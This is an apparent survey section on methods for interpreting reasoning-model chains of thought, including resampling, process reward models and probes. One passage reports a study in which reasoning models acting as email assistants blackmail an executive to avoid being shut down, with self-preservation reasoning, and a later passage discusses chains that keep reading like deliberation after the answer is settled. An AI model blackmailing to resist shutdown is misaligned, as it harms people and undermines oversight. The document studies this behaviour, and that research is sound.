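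### Resampling whole sentences

Regenerating a long chain from every sentence takes less compute than regenerating it from every token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem and had the model continue each chain 100 times from every sentence. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens. If the continuations were about as long as the rest of the original chain, the model generated roughly 30 million tokens per chain.

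Bogdan and colleagues define the importance of a sentence by comparing two sets of continuations. In one set, the sentence stays and the model writes what follows. In the other, the model starts just before the sentence and writes something in its place. The importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answer distributions:

importance = Σ_a q(a) ln( q(a) / p(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of answer a when the sentence stays, and q(a) is its share when the model replaces the sentence. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows as they become more different.

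The model often replaces a sentence with another that means the same, which lowers the sentence's measured importance. In the running example, 60% of the replacements for "The current year is 2021" give 2021 again, and the sentence's importance is 0.58 nats. If only the replacements with a different meaning count, all of them give 2024, and the importance rises to 2.65 nats. Bogdan and colleagues use this second version. They measure similarity of meaning with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and keep only replacements whose similarity to the original is below the median of their data.

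The filter may discard replacements that matter, because two sentences that differ only in a year may have nearly identical embeddings. Some sentences also have few real alternatives, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when, for example, fewer than ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning.

The most influential sentences stated a plan, expressed doubt or turned back, such as one that begins with "Wait". Calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences, had less influence, as did recalled facts. A second, smaller reasoning model showed the same pattern. This is probably because the calculations mostly follow from the method once the model has chosen it. In the example, the choice of year is the plan and the name that comes after it is the calculation.

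Results from different studies are hard to compare because the answer distribution depends on the sampling temperature. *Thought Anchors* sampled at 0.6 and *Forking Fast* at 1.0. In the example, Queen Elizabeth would start at 69% instead of 59% if the temperature were 0.5. Designers of a display should resample at the temperature its users' model runs at, or state the difference.

### When a removed idea comes back

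Deleting a sentence from the chain doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may reach the same idea again a few lines later from the facts in the question. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time when a certain idea appears anywhere in its chain, and 20% of the time when it never appears. If the model brings the idea back in 80% of the continuations after the sentence is deleted, the share of A falls only to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. This is a drop of 14 percentage points, whereas keeping the idea out of the chain entirely would lower the share by 70.

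In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut the chain repeatedly to deal with deleted ideas that return. After each new continuation, the software looks for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the match is close enough, it cuts there and has the model continue again. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. A stricter measure of importance counts only continuations in which the idea never returns.

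They tried this on a well-known test of misbehaviour. The model plays an email assistant at an invented company and learns that an executive will shut it down that afternoon. Other emails reveal that the executive is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains that led the model to blackmail the executive and generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

By the ordinary measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important, but the stricter measure showed differences between them. Sentences that set out a plan had a clear effect on whether the model went on to blackmail the executive. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", would probably alarm a reader most, but they disappeared after one to four rounds, and their complete removal changed the outcome by a negligible 0.001 to 0.003 on the divergence scale. Macar and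 colleagues caution that the method covers only the text, so it can't rule out that something like self-preservation is at work inside the model.

The stricter measure can introduce selection bias because it uses only continuations in which an idea never returns. Some of them may lack the idea because the model was already following a different line of reasoning, and part of the measured effect would then come from that reasoning.

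Editing a sentence by hand is a simpler test, but an edit that changes nothing is poor evidence that the sentence doesn't matter, because the model may ignore text it would not have written. Macar and colleagues inserted into the blackmail chains either handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern or sentences from other chains, and the blackmail rate barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The contrast was less clear on mathematics problems.

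### Cheaper ways to look for forks

Macar and colleagues consider resampling too computationally demanding for monitoring a model as it works and suitable mainly for later analysis. Several shortcuts are meant to reduce the computation by estimating where the chain could turn toward a different answer.

High next-word uncertainty does not always mark a fork. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests the link on one chain by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, for a problem from the AIME competition. The researchers estimated the chance of a correct answer from 16 continuations at each of 128 line breaks, then used different scores to choose ten places each. Six of the ten places chosen using a score based on token probabilities were in a stretch where every continuation was already correct.

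A different score did better. At each line break, the software interrupts the model with a phrase like "So the final answer is" and reads the probabilities of the next token. It marks the places where they change most from one line break to the next. The changes in the chance of success at its ten marks added up to 1.56, against 0.44 for the score based on token probabilities. Each interruption needs only about ten tokens, while a full continuation may need thousands. Some of the changes in the chance of success may be noise, though. If that chance were a constant 50%, two neighbouring estimates from 16 continuations would still differ by at least 25 points, the threshold for a pivot in this chain, about one time in five.

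This was one illustrative chain, but the same paper also compares the scores across eight combinations of model and problem set. In each combination, one of the three scores based on shifts in the model's current answer ranked first. Two of those three need access to the model's internal activations, so the result can't be credited to the interruption method alone.

Bogdan and colleagues are more sceptical of interrupting the model. When they ranked sentences by how much each changed the answer the model gave when interrupted, calculations ranked highest, and the planning sentences that led to them ranked lower. Interruption measures the answer the model would give at that point, rather than the one it would eventually reach, which resampling measures. A model that has just chosen a good method may be very likely to succeed but still unable to give the answer.

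Next-word uncertainty may also have some use. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) looks at jumps in entropy, where the uncertainty is much higher than at the token before. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, resampling at the largest jumps produced about 1.36 times as many different final answers as resampling where the entropy rose least or fell. This doesn't establish that the jumps are forks, because varied answers show only that the outcome is still open at that position, not that the next token settles it. In the head-of-state example, resampling from the first word of the chain yields both monarchs just as often as resampling from the year.

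A safer way to save computation when looking for jumps of 10 points or more is to skip every token with a probability above 0.9, since the limit on single-token jumps means none of them can cause one. In the competition chains by Qwen3-8B described earlier, this would rule out more than half of the positions. The method works only for single tokens, because a sentence contains many small choices whose effects can add up.

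Another approach spreads the continuations over many chains. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, collected 500 chains for each version of a résumé, and continued each chain once from every sentence. They averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, the share of "yes" answers rose by 7.5 percentage points after a remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate. For another, it fell by 5.9 points after a remark that the candidate was bilingual. Effects of this size would be hard to tell from noise in a single chain with 100 continuations per sentence. The averages describe how the model tends to respond to such remarks, but they can't show a reader which sentences the answer in a particular chain depended on.

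Bigelow and colleagues also hoped that a model's internal activations might reveal forks without any sampling.

### Forks in both directions

A fork is not the same as an error, but readers can easily confuse the two, especially if a display colours the fork red. One of the chains in *Thought Anchors* shows the difference. The model has to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five hexadecimal digits stands for four binary digits, which makes 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19.

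The share of continuations that ended correctly fell as the model pursued its first idea. It rose sharply at the thirteenth sentence, the fork, because there the model switched to converting the number to decimal and working from that. The conversion gave 19, the model pointed out the conflict with its earlier result, and much later it explained the mistake about the leading digit. Interrupting the model at the fork for an immediate answer would not have revealed the change, because the model had only stated a plan.

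The GSM8K chain with the brackets forked in the other direction, from a correct answer to a wrong one. A reader who doesn't know the right answer can't distinguish the two cases by the height of the curve. The reader sees only that one answer replaced another, and has to check the passage to find out whether the change was an improvement.

A stable answer is no more reliable as a sign of truth. If the model gave "2021" a probability of 0.99, the curve for Queen Elizabeth would start at 94% and stay almost flat up to the wrong answer. Similarly, in its chain about the actress, GPT-3.5 named Mia Sara and then placed her in a film in which she did not appear. This second false statement did not change the curve, because the answer was already fixed.

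A chain can also reach a wrong answer without a fork. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. They selected 40 questions where the hint worked, and for each one a chain that ended with that option and never mentioned the hint. Then they removed the hint and had the model continue the chain 100 times from its first few sentences. They repeated this with more and more of the chain.

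The share of continuations that gave the professor's answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Each sentence slightly favoured the hinted option, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often in the hinted chains. A display that marks only abrupt changes would leave most of such a chain uncoloured, even though the answer distribution changed a lot from the first sentence to the last. Drawing the whole curve would show this gradual change.

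## Confidence that a single step is correct

Step confidence is a score meant to estimate how likely a given step is to be correct, which neither token probabilities nor answer curves show. A tool can get this score by asking the model, training a separate checker, or comparing the step with other solutions to the same problem.

### What counts as correct

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, describe a question about a literary magazine, the *Bellingham Review*. It asks for the palindrome (a number that reads the same backwards) closest to the founding year of the magazine's publisher. The magazine dates from 1977 and the publisher, a university, from 1886. The model used the magazine's year. Here are three invented steps that could appear in a chain with this mistake:

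| Step | Does it agree with the facts? | Does it follow from what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| "The publisher dates from 1977." | No | No |
| "So the closest palindrome is 1991." | No | Yes |
| "So the closest palindrome is 1881." | Yes | No |

The calculation in the step that reaches 1991 is correct, but it uses a wrong starting year from an earlier step. The step that reaches 1881 gives the correct answer to the question, but that answer does not follow from 1977.

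Existing methods treat such steps differently. PARC, a 2025 technique that Liu and colleagues compare with their own, links each step to the earlier steps it relies on and checks it against them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) marks only the position of the first error, because the meaning of "correct" may become ambiguous after it. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the steps and instructed it to check both the value and the logic, so a label of "incorrect" could mean a wrong value or faulty logic.

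### Asking the model for a number

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) contains a typical prompt for stated confidence. The model receives its own unfinished chain and gives a percentage, where 0% means a fatal flaw, 1% to 49% means shaky reasoning, and 51% to 99% means sound reasoning with some room for error. The percentage estimates the chance that the whole chain will end in a correct answer. A correct step that follows an earlier mistake should therefore get a low number, so a display can't present that number as confidence in the latest step.

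Liu and colleagues had the model judge whether the current step was correct, and used the probability of the reply "true" as the score. Across three models and three sets of questions, a random correct step scored higher than a random incorrect one 40% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. The set-up may partly explain this result. In all nine combinations, the average gap between score and accuracy was almost as large as the accuracy itself, which would happen if nearly every score were close to zero. The models may have given the word "true" very little probability, whatever the step. The result is therefore poor evidence about what a model would say if it could think first and then state a number.

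Most research on stated confidence concerns whole answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses per mathematics question from each of three fairly small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 50%. Wrong answers had the same few high confidence values as correct ones.

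Training can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, but in reinforcement learning the model learns only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model states it. In the training run they examined, stated confidence became better calibrated on average but no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

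To counter the bunching of stated answer confidence, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples whose confidence values are spread evenly over the whole range. With one common reward, this reduced the average calibration error from 14% to 9% on eight mathematics sets and from 31% to 18% on eight sets of general questions. They did not test whether stated step confidence bunches in the same way. If it does, a display based on it would give nearly every step the same colour.

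*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one confidence estimate before it reasons and another after it answers. It trains the first to match the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second to match whether the particular answer was correct. In the head-of-state example, 41% of runs name King Charles, so the ideal first estimate is 41%. The ideal second estimate is 100% in those runs and 0% in the others.

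For a model with seven billion parameters, the second estimate had a calibration error of 2.8% on mathematics problems, compared with 5.9% for the best method that used a single estimate. These results are probably slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. For a model with 30 billion parameters, another method had almost the same calibration error as CALIBER (2.3% against 2.2%). But it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones only 51% of the time, against 80% for CALIBER, apparently because it gave nearly the same confidence for every answer.

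The change between the two estimates could show whether the reasoning made the model more or less confident. On questions outside mathematics, the smaller model raised its estimate by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was correct and lowered it by 3.6 when its answer was wrong. Such small changes would be hard to interpret in a single chain. They also can't show which step was responsible, since the model gives estimates only at the beginning and the end.

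*CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's reasoning justifies its confidence in its answer. It measures confidence as the probability the model gives its chosen option in a multiple-choice question, not as a number the model states. A second language model, which does not know the correct answer, then rates how well the reasoning supports that option on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the model picks the right answer with near-perfect confidence, but its reasoning includes the claim that bats lay eggs.

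Xiong and colleagues trained three models to narrow the gap between their confidence and the support score a judge gave their reasoning. The largest improvement was for Gemma 2 9B on medical exam questions, where the average gap fell from 18 percentage points to 6, mostly because the support score rose from 81% to 94%. After training, the model got only 56% of the questions right, and its confidence was still about 42 points too high. The support score can therefore be high and match the model's confidence when the answer is wrong. The judge also scores the reasoning as a whole, so a reader can't use the score to tell which step to doubt.

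### Training a separate checker

Developers train a process reward model to score each step of a chain of thought. They mostly use it to choose between candidate solutions or to reward another model during training, but a display could also use its scores to colour-code the steps for readers.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct, while others estimate the chance that the chain will eventually reach a correct answer. The two scores can differ a lot. In the chain about the hexadecimal number 66666, the mistaken step that arrived at 20 binary digits should get a low score for correctness, but its score for eventual success should depend on how often the model recovers from the mistake.

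The chance of eventual success equals the height of the correct answer's curve in resampling. A process reward model of this kind estimates it without generating any continuations. But this chance also depends on which model is writing, because a strong model recovers from mistakes that a weak one doesn't correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the reward model's input doesn't include this information. It would give the same text the same score whichever model had to finish it.

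Park and colleagues tested two process reward models by continuing chains many times from each step and comparing the models' scores with the success rates. Both models' scores tended to be too high, especially for chains from weaker language models and for harder problems. Some scores were close to 1 although almost every continuation failed. A standard correction that rescales all the scores did not fix this sufficiently. Park and colleagues then retrained the last layer of each reward model on measured success rates to predict several values, such as one that the true rate should exceed 90% of the time. They report small calibration errors after this change, but the retraining requires running many continuations at least once, which is the computation a process reward model is supposed to avoid.

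If a step's score is too high, the reader may skip a bad step, and if it is too low, the reader checks a sound one unnecessarily. Ordinary measures treat these errors alike, so *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds a measure that counts only overestimates. It penalizes a checker for giving 0.9 to a step with a success rate of 0.5, but not for giving 0.5 to a step with a success rate of 0.9.

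A single number also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Training labels often come from a handful of continuations, and 3 successes out of 4 give the same 75% as 30 out of 40, but the standard error is 22 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a checker on the counts themselves, so that it outputs an estimated success rate and a measure of how reliable that estimate is. A display could fade the colour of steps whose estimates are unreliable.

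*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a more general checker, which assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. The checker is given a solution split into steps and asked which step contains the first error, with "none" as one of the options. It is run with the options in forward and reverse order, and the two results are averaged to reduce any preference for options in a particular position.

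On ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions, this checker scored 0.77 out of 1 for finding the first error, and a dedicated process reward model scored 0.72. The comparison is not quite even, because the checker has 26 billion parameters and the reward model has seven billion, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the checker. When they used the ordinary token probabilities of the checker's underlying language model instead, the score was only 0.68, so the special training does seem to help.

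A checker can find the right step and still give inaccurate probabilities. When Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same checker to score final answers on problems that a small model mostly failed, its average probability was 28%, while 17% of the answers were correct. Park and colleagues found similar overestimates on hard problems, but for steps rather than answers. Unless a developer has tested a process reward model on the same kind of problem and with the same model writing the steps, a score of 0.9 is best read as ranking a step above one scored 0.7, not as a 90% probability.

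### Comparing a step with other solutions

Stepwise Confidence Attribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, scores steps from their text alone, without token probabilities or human labels, so it can be used on commercial models that return only text. It is based on the idea that correct solutions to a problem tend to pass through the same intermediate results, even if they differ in wording and order. A step gets a high score if many correct solutions share it and a low score if none of them contains it.

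The method starts by sampling 20 solutions to each problem and keeping those with the correct final answer. The simpler of its two versions, called NIBS, then scores a step t by comparing it with every step t′ in each correct solution S:

c(t) = average over S of [ max over t′ in S of sim(t, t′) ]

A variant replaces the maximum with the mean. The similarity, sim, is either the closeness of two embeddings or the output of a model trained to detect whether one sentence implies another.

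It makes a large difference which solutions count as correct. Suppose the software matches steps exactly and applies the method to many runs of the head-of-state example. The share of solutions that contain each year would be:

| Solutions used for comparison | "2021" | "2024" |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 7% | 93% |
| All of them | 60% | 40% |
| Those with the most common answer | 97% | 3% |

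The software gives the false year a low score if it has the correct answer, but almost the maximum score if it has to rely on the majority answer, because most runs end with Queen Elizabeth.

The second version, GIBS, reduces this dependence on known answers. It turns each solution into a graph, with intermediate results as nodes and the operations that connect them as edges. The software compares the graph of the solution being scored with that of each correct solution and finds the largest part they share. The support for a step, m, is the share of correct solutions for which the step belongs to this common part. A small neural network learns to predict the support from a single graph, so it can then score a new chain without a known answer or other sampled solutions.

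Liu and colleagues trained this network on 2,000 graphs and averaged their results over 10,000 solutions per dataset. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method ranked a correct step above an incorrect one, as a range over three models:

| Score | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MoreHopQA (combining facts) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 37–48% | 25–40% | 38–51% |
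| Mean token entropy | 41–52% | 55–61% | 51–52% |
| NIBS, implication, maximum | 66–75% | 49–67% | 52–60% |
| GIBS | 69–79% | 65–81% | 58–69% |

GIBS came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. But on competition problems it ranked only 58% of pairs correctly for two of the three models, which would not help a reader much. The choice of similarity measure also matters. NIBS with embeddings and the maximum did worse than chance in eight of the nine combinations, possibly because sentences that differ only in a number have similar embeddings.

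In these experiments, the models wrote their chains in a fixed format that was easy to convert into graphs. Ordinary reasoning has no such format. On PRM800K, a set of free-form GPT-4 solutions with step labels from people, the best version of NIBS ranked 82% of pairs correctly, but GIBS ranked only 66% correctly. Liu and colleagues also checked wrong solutions by hand and found that the step with the lowest GIBS score was the one a person would blame in 40 of 50 solutions by one model and 30 of 50 by another.

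Replacing the correct answers used in training with each model's most common answers affected some models more than others. On MoreHopQA, performance fell from 81% to 78% for one reasoning model and hardly at all for another, but it fell from 65% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose most common answers were usually wrong.

The paper's conclusion calls the scores well calibrated, but its own results don't support that. The average gap between the GIBS score and the actual share of correct steps was between 18 and 41 percentage points. The training objective probably contributes to this. For a predicted score p and a support m, it minimises

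H(p) + λ·CE(p, m)

The cross-entropy, CE, pulls the score p towards m, while minimising H, the entropy of p, pushes p towards 0 or 1. With λ = 1, a step that appears in 70% of the correct solutions would score about 0.90. Even a perfect prediction of m would only be the share of correct solutions that contain the step, not the chance that the step is true.

Liu and colleagues warn that a model may write a false step with high probability because the step repeats a common misconception. The low figures for mean token probability fit this warning, since incorrect steps usually had higher token probabilities than correct ones. But mean entropy, which normally agrees with token probability, did not show the same reversal on MoreHopQA, so part of the effect may come from how the scores were computed.

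The second warning is that a correct step may have a low probability because it is unusual. Liu and colleagues say that their method avoids this as long as the step appears in at least one correct solution, but their formulas average over all the correct solutions, so a rare step still gets low support. If nine correct solutions to a quadratic equation use the formula and one uses factoring, the factoring step has a support of only 0.1. They checked the fifth of steps with the lowest GIBS scores and found that 15% to 22% were correct. This measures how often a low score is a false alarm, but not how many of the unusual correct steps get low scores.

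### From step scores to a chain score

Readers may also want a single figure for the whole chain. Suppose a chain has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each step in a ten-step chain is scored as 95% likely to be correct, and errors are independent, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of being correct. Small errors in the scores compound too. If each step is actually 90% likely to be correct, the chance for the whole chain falls to about 35%.

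Errors are rarely independent, however. A wrong founding year makes the later steps that use it wrong too, and a model that misreads a question may repeat the misreading throughout. Errors are also more common in hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 99% of steps correct, and half are hard, with 91% correct. Using the average of 95% gives a ten-step chain a 60% chance of being flawless, but the chance is 90% for an easy problem and 39% for a hard one.

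Ten steps scored at 95% each only show that the chance of a flawless chain is between 50% and 95% if we don't assume the steps are independent. The chance is 50% if no chain contains more than one error, and 95% if all ten steps always fail together. The upper limit equals the lowest score in the chain, so a display that reports the lowest score shows the highest chance of a flawless chain that the scores allow.

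Multiplying the step scores gives the exact probability that the whole chain is correct if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't need to multiply because they ask about the first error, and the probability of "none" is already the probability that the chain has no mistake.

For long chains, the chance that every step is correct may not be what a reader needs. The chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and multiplying a 95% chance for each sentence gives 0.06%. Yet a chain can correct a mistake and still reach the right answer, as the one about 66666 did. A product of step scores doesn't account for such corrections, and a score for the answer has to.

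## Signals inside the model and what the written chain leaves out

A score for the answer can also come from inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The model computes its next-word probabilities from these lists, so they may contain information about where the reasoning is heading that a reader can't see in the words. Researchers use probes to try to extract this information.

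### How a probe works

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one position, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. To train the probe, researchers collect many chains, record h at chosen positions and label each record with the outcome they want to predict. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until p matches the labels as closely as possible, and test the probe on held-out examples. A trained probe needs one small calculation per position, while resampling needs many full continuations.

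A probe can be trained to predict the answer the chain eventually gave, whether an answer was correct, or the answer distribution found by resampling. In the head-of-state example, once the model has written "2021", an ideal probe for the eventual answer would give Queen Elizabeth 95%, while an ideal probe for correctness would put the probability of a correct answer at 5%.

Just before the model writes the year, the text is the same in every run, and so are the activations, apart from rounding. No probe can therefore predict whether the decoder will draw "2021" or "2024", and the best possible estimate of the chance that the final answer will be Queen Elizabeth is 59%. An ideal probe for the final answer would reproduce the resampling curve with a fraction of the compute.

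### Information the model may not use

Activations also hold information that may not affect the answer, such as a token's position in the chain. If early positions succeed more often than late ones, a probe can score well by reading the position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with control probes, which are trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position and so can learn only how often each position succeeds. On the ranking scale where chance is 50%, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 28 percentage points for one model and 26 for another, so position alone did not explain their scores.

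A probe may also duplicate what anyone can see in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to write conclusions. For a four-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the visible answer, including its length and format, ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 95% to 97% of the time, compared with 82% to 84% for probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader would notice without a probe.

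Han and colleagues measured how accurately a probe could read the model's final answer before the model wrote it. The probe was right 18% of the time, which was chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Its accuracy rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before. In that experiment, a high probe reading mostly meant that the model was about to write the answer.

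To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. One method, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to flip models' decisions about calling a tool, and directions taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that probes could predict instruction-tuned models' final answers before the models had written any reasoning, with a ranking score above 90% on most tasks, and that steering along the probe's direction flipped many answers.

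Researchers can also disable a component. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a number puzzle and found that switching off as few as three attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens, could stop it from checking its answers. Disabling gives better evidence of what the model uses than a probe's accuracy does. It also gives better evidence than steering, because the model may not normally rely on a direction that can change its answer when researchers add it.

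### Predicting and steering the answer distribution

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger, Bigelow and a colleague tested whether activations could reveal forks without sampling. They used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the answer distribution at every token of ten chains that Llama-3.2 3B Instruct had generated for multiple-choice algebra problems. They then trained a linear probe to predict each distribution from Llama's activations at that token. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the activations of Gemma-2 2B, which processed the chains but did not generate them.

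| Basis of the prediction | Average error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's activations | 0.11 |

If the true distribution is an even split between two answers, an error of 0.11 nats corresponds to predicting 72% against 28%, and an error of 0.19 nats to predicting 78% against 22%. Llama's activations were somewhat more informative than Gemma's, which suggests that they contain information about the outcome that the text doesn't. But Gemma's activations gave about nine tenths of the improvement that Llama's did over the guess based on the most common answer, so most of what the probe could predict was available to another model reading the same words.

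The test was also fairly easy. Zur and colleagues held back some token positions for testing, apparently from the same chains they used for training. Neighbouring positions usually have almost the same answer distribution, so a probe could do well by recognizing which stretch of the chain it was in. The result doesn't show that the probe would work on a new question.

In a second experiment, they steered Llama on four problems where its most common answer came up in 40% to 60% of runs. For each target answer, they averaged the activations over 500 runs that ended with it and subtracted the average over 500 runs that didn't. They added this difference to the activations from a given token onwards, generated ten continuations, and measured how much the share of the target answer rose.

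One problem was to find the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The correct answer is a 3% profit. The chain's 114th token was "loss", and from there the answer distribution shifted sharply to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer was fairly successful before that token and almost never worked after it. Across the positions in this chain, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer without steering. The average correlation over the four problems was 0.64.

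Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. However, they correlated steering with the probability of one answer, which doesn't measure uncertainty. The model is nearly certain when that probability is 99%, but also when it is 1%, because it is then nearly certain of something else. Each success rate also has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points because it is based on ten continuations.

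The steering direction came from late in the chains, where the text probably already contained the answer, so this may be a poor place to look for signs of a future answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that models represent past behaviour differently from future behaviour. For an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe trained only on activations from the final answer was much worse at predicting what the model would do than one trained on activations from every sentence. A probe used in a display therefore needs to be trained at the kind of position the display will mark.

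### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then check it or try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split chains of thought at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that each piece contained an intermediate answer. They used a second language model to judge whether each answer was correct, and trained a small probe to predict that judgement from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece. They tested six open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles.

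When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probe ranked a correct intermediate answer above an incorrect one 67% of the time for an eight-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, and over 90% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Its average calibration error was 10% or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

When the questions changed, ranking and calibration came apart. These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter model, with the calibration error in brackets:

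| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% (5%) | 80% (8%) | 69% (25%) | 56% (10%) |
| MATH | 83% (4%) | 84% (3%) | 76% (28%) | 63% (8%) |
| Logic puzzles | 77% (17%) | 74% (19%) | 81% (31%) | 67% (7%) |

A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked AIME answers about as well as one trained on AIME (81% against 80%), but its probabilities were off by an average of 31 percentage points. A display based on it would order answers reasonably well but show badly wrong percentages. The AIME test had only 30 problems, so the exact values are uncertain.

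Zhang and colleagues also report that the probe could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and 79% at best. But about 77% of the intermediate answers in that set were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have nearly matched the probe's best accuracy and beaten its early accuracy. The probe did pick up some signal, since its ranking score also rose towards the end of the piece.

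The same study illustrates how a model can contain information that it does not fully use. When the researchers stopped each chain at the first intermediate answer that the probe scored at 0.9 or more, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The result shows only that the eight-billion-parameter model did not use it fully, since without it the model might have written even more.

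### A settled answer behind unsettled text

*Reasoning Theater* compares a probe with what the text has disclosed so far. Boppana and colleagues used a probe that pools information from all the tokens up to a given point, because a probe that read a single token did little better than chance. For comparison, they also interrupted the model and forced it to answer. Separately, they had a second language model read the chain so far and name the answer it indicated, or say that it indicated none.

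Boppana and colleagues call a chain performative when it continues to read like deliberation although the model is already confident of its answer. They tested models on 528 questions from MMLU, which mainly require recall, and 157 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the text reader's, with zero meaning that both rose at the same rate. The difference for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.44 on MMLU and 0.23 on GPQA-Diamond.

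Part of the gap comes from the design. The probe had to choose an option, while the text reader could decline. The probe could also do well on an easy question because the answer was predictable from the question. Early success on MMLU therefore doesn't prove that the model had decided, although forced answers were also accurate early on.

In one chain, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% confidence before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. In another chain, about Python 3 code, the probe reached 90% for an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model began to discuss the difference between the versions, and the probe and the text both switched to another answer.

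Visible hesitation was only a weak sign that the model was still undecided. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. In these chains, 2.0% of steps reconsidered something, turned back or announced a sudden realization, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such steps were therefore only about twice as common in the other chains, although the paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. If the chains in both groups were equally long, almost a quarter of the hesitant steps would come from chains where the probe stayed at 90% or more.

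The timing was also inconsistent. Reconsiderations by DeepSeek-R1 were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as in other stretches on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, hesitation tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed substantially with the length of the window or the size of the shift.

### What a reader can infer from "wait"

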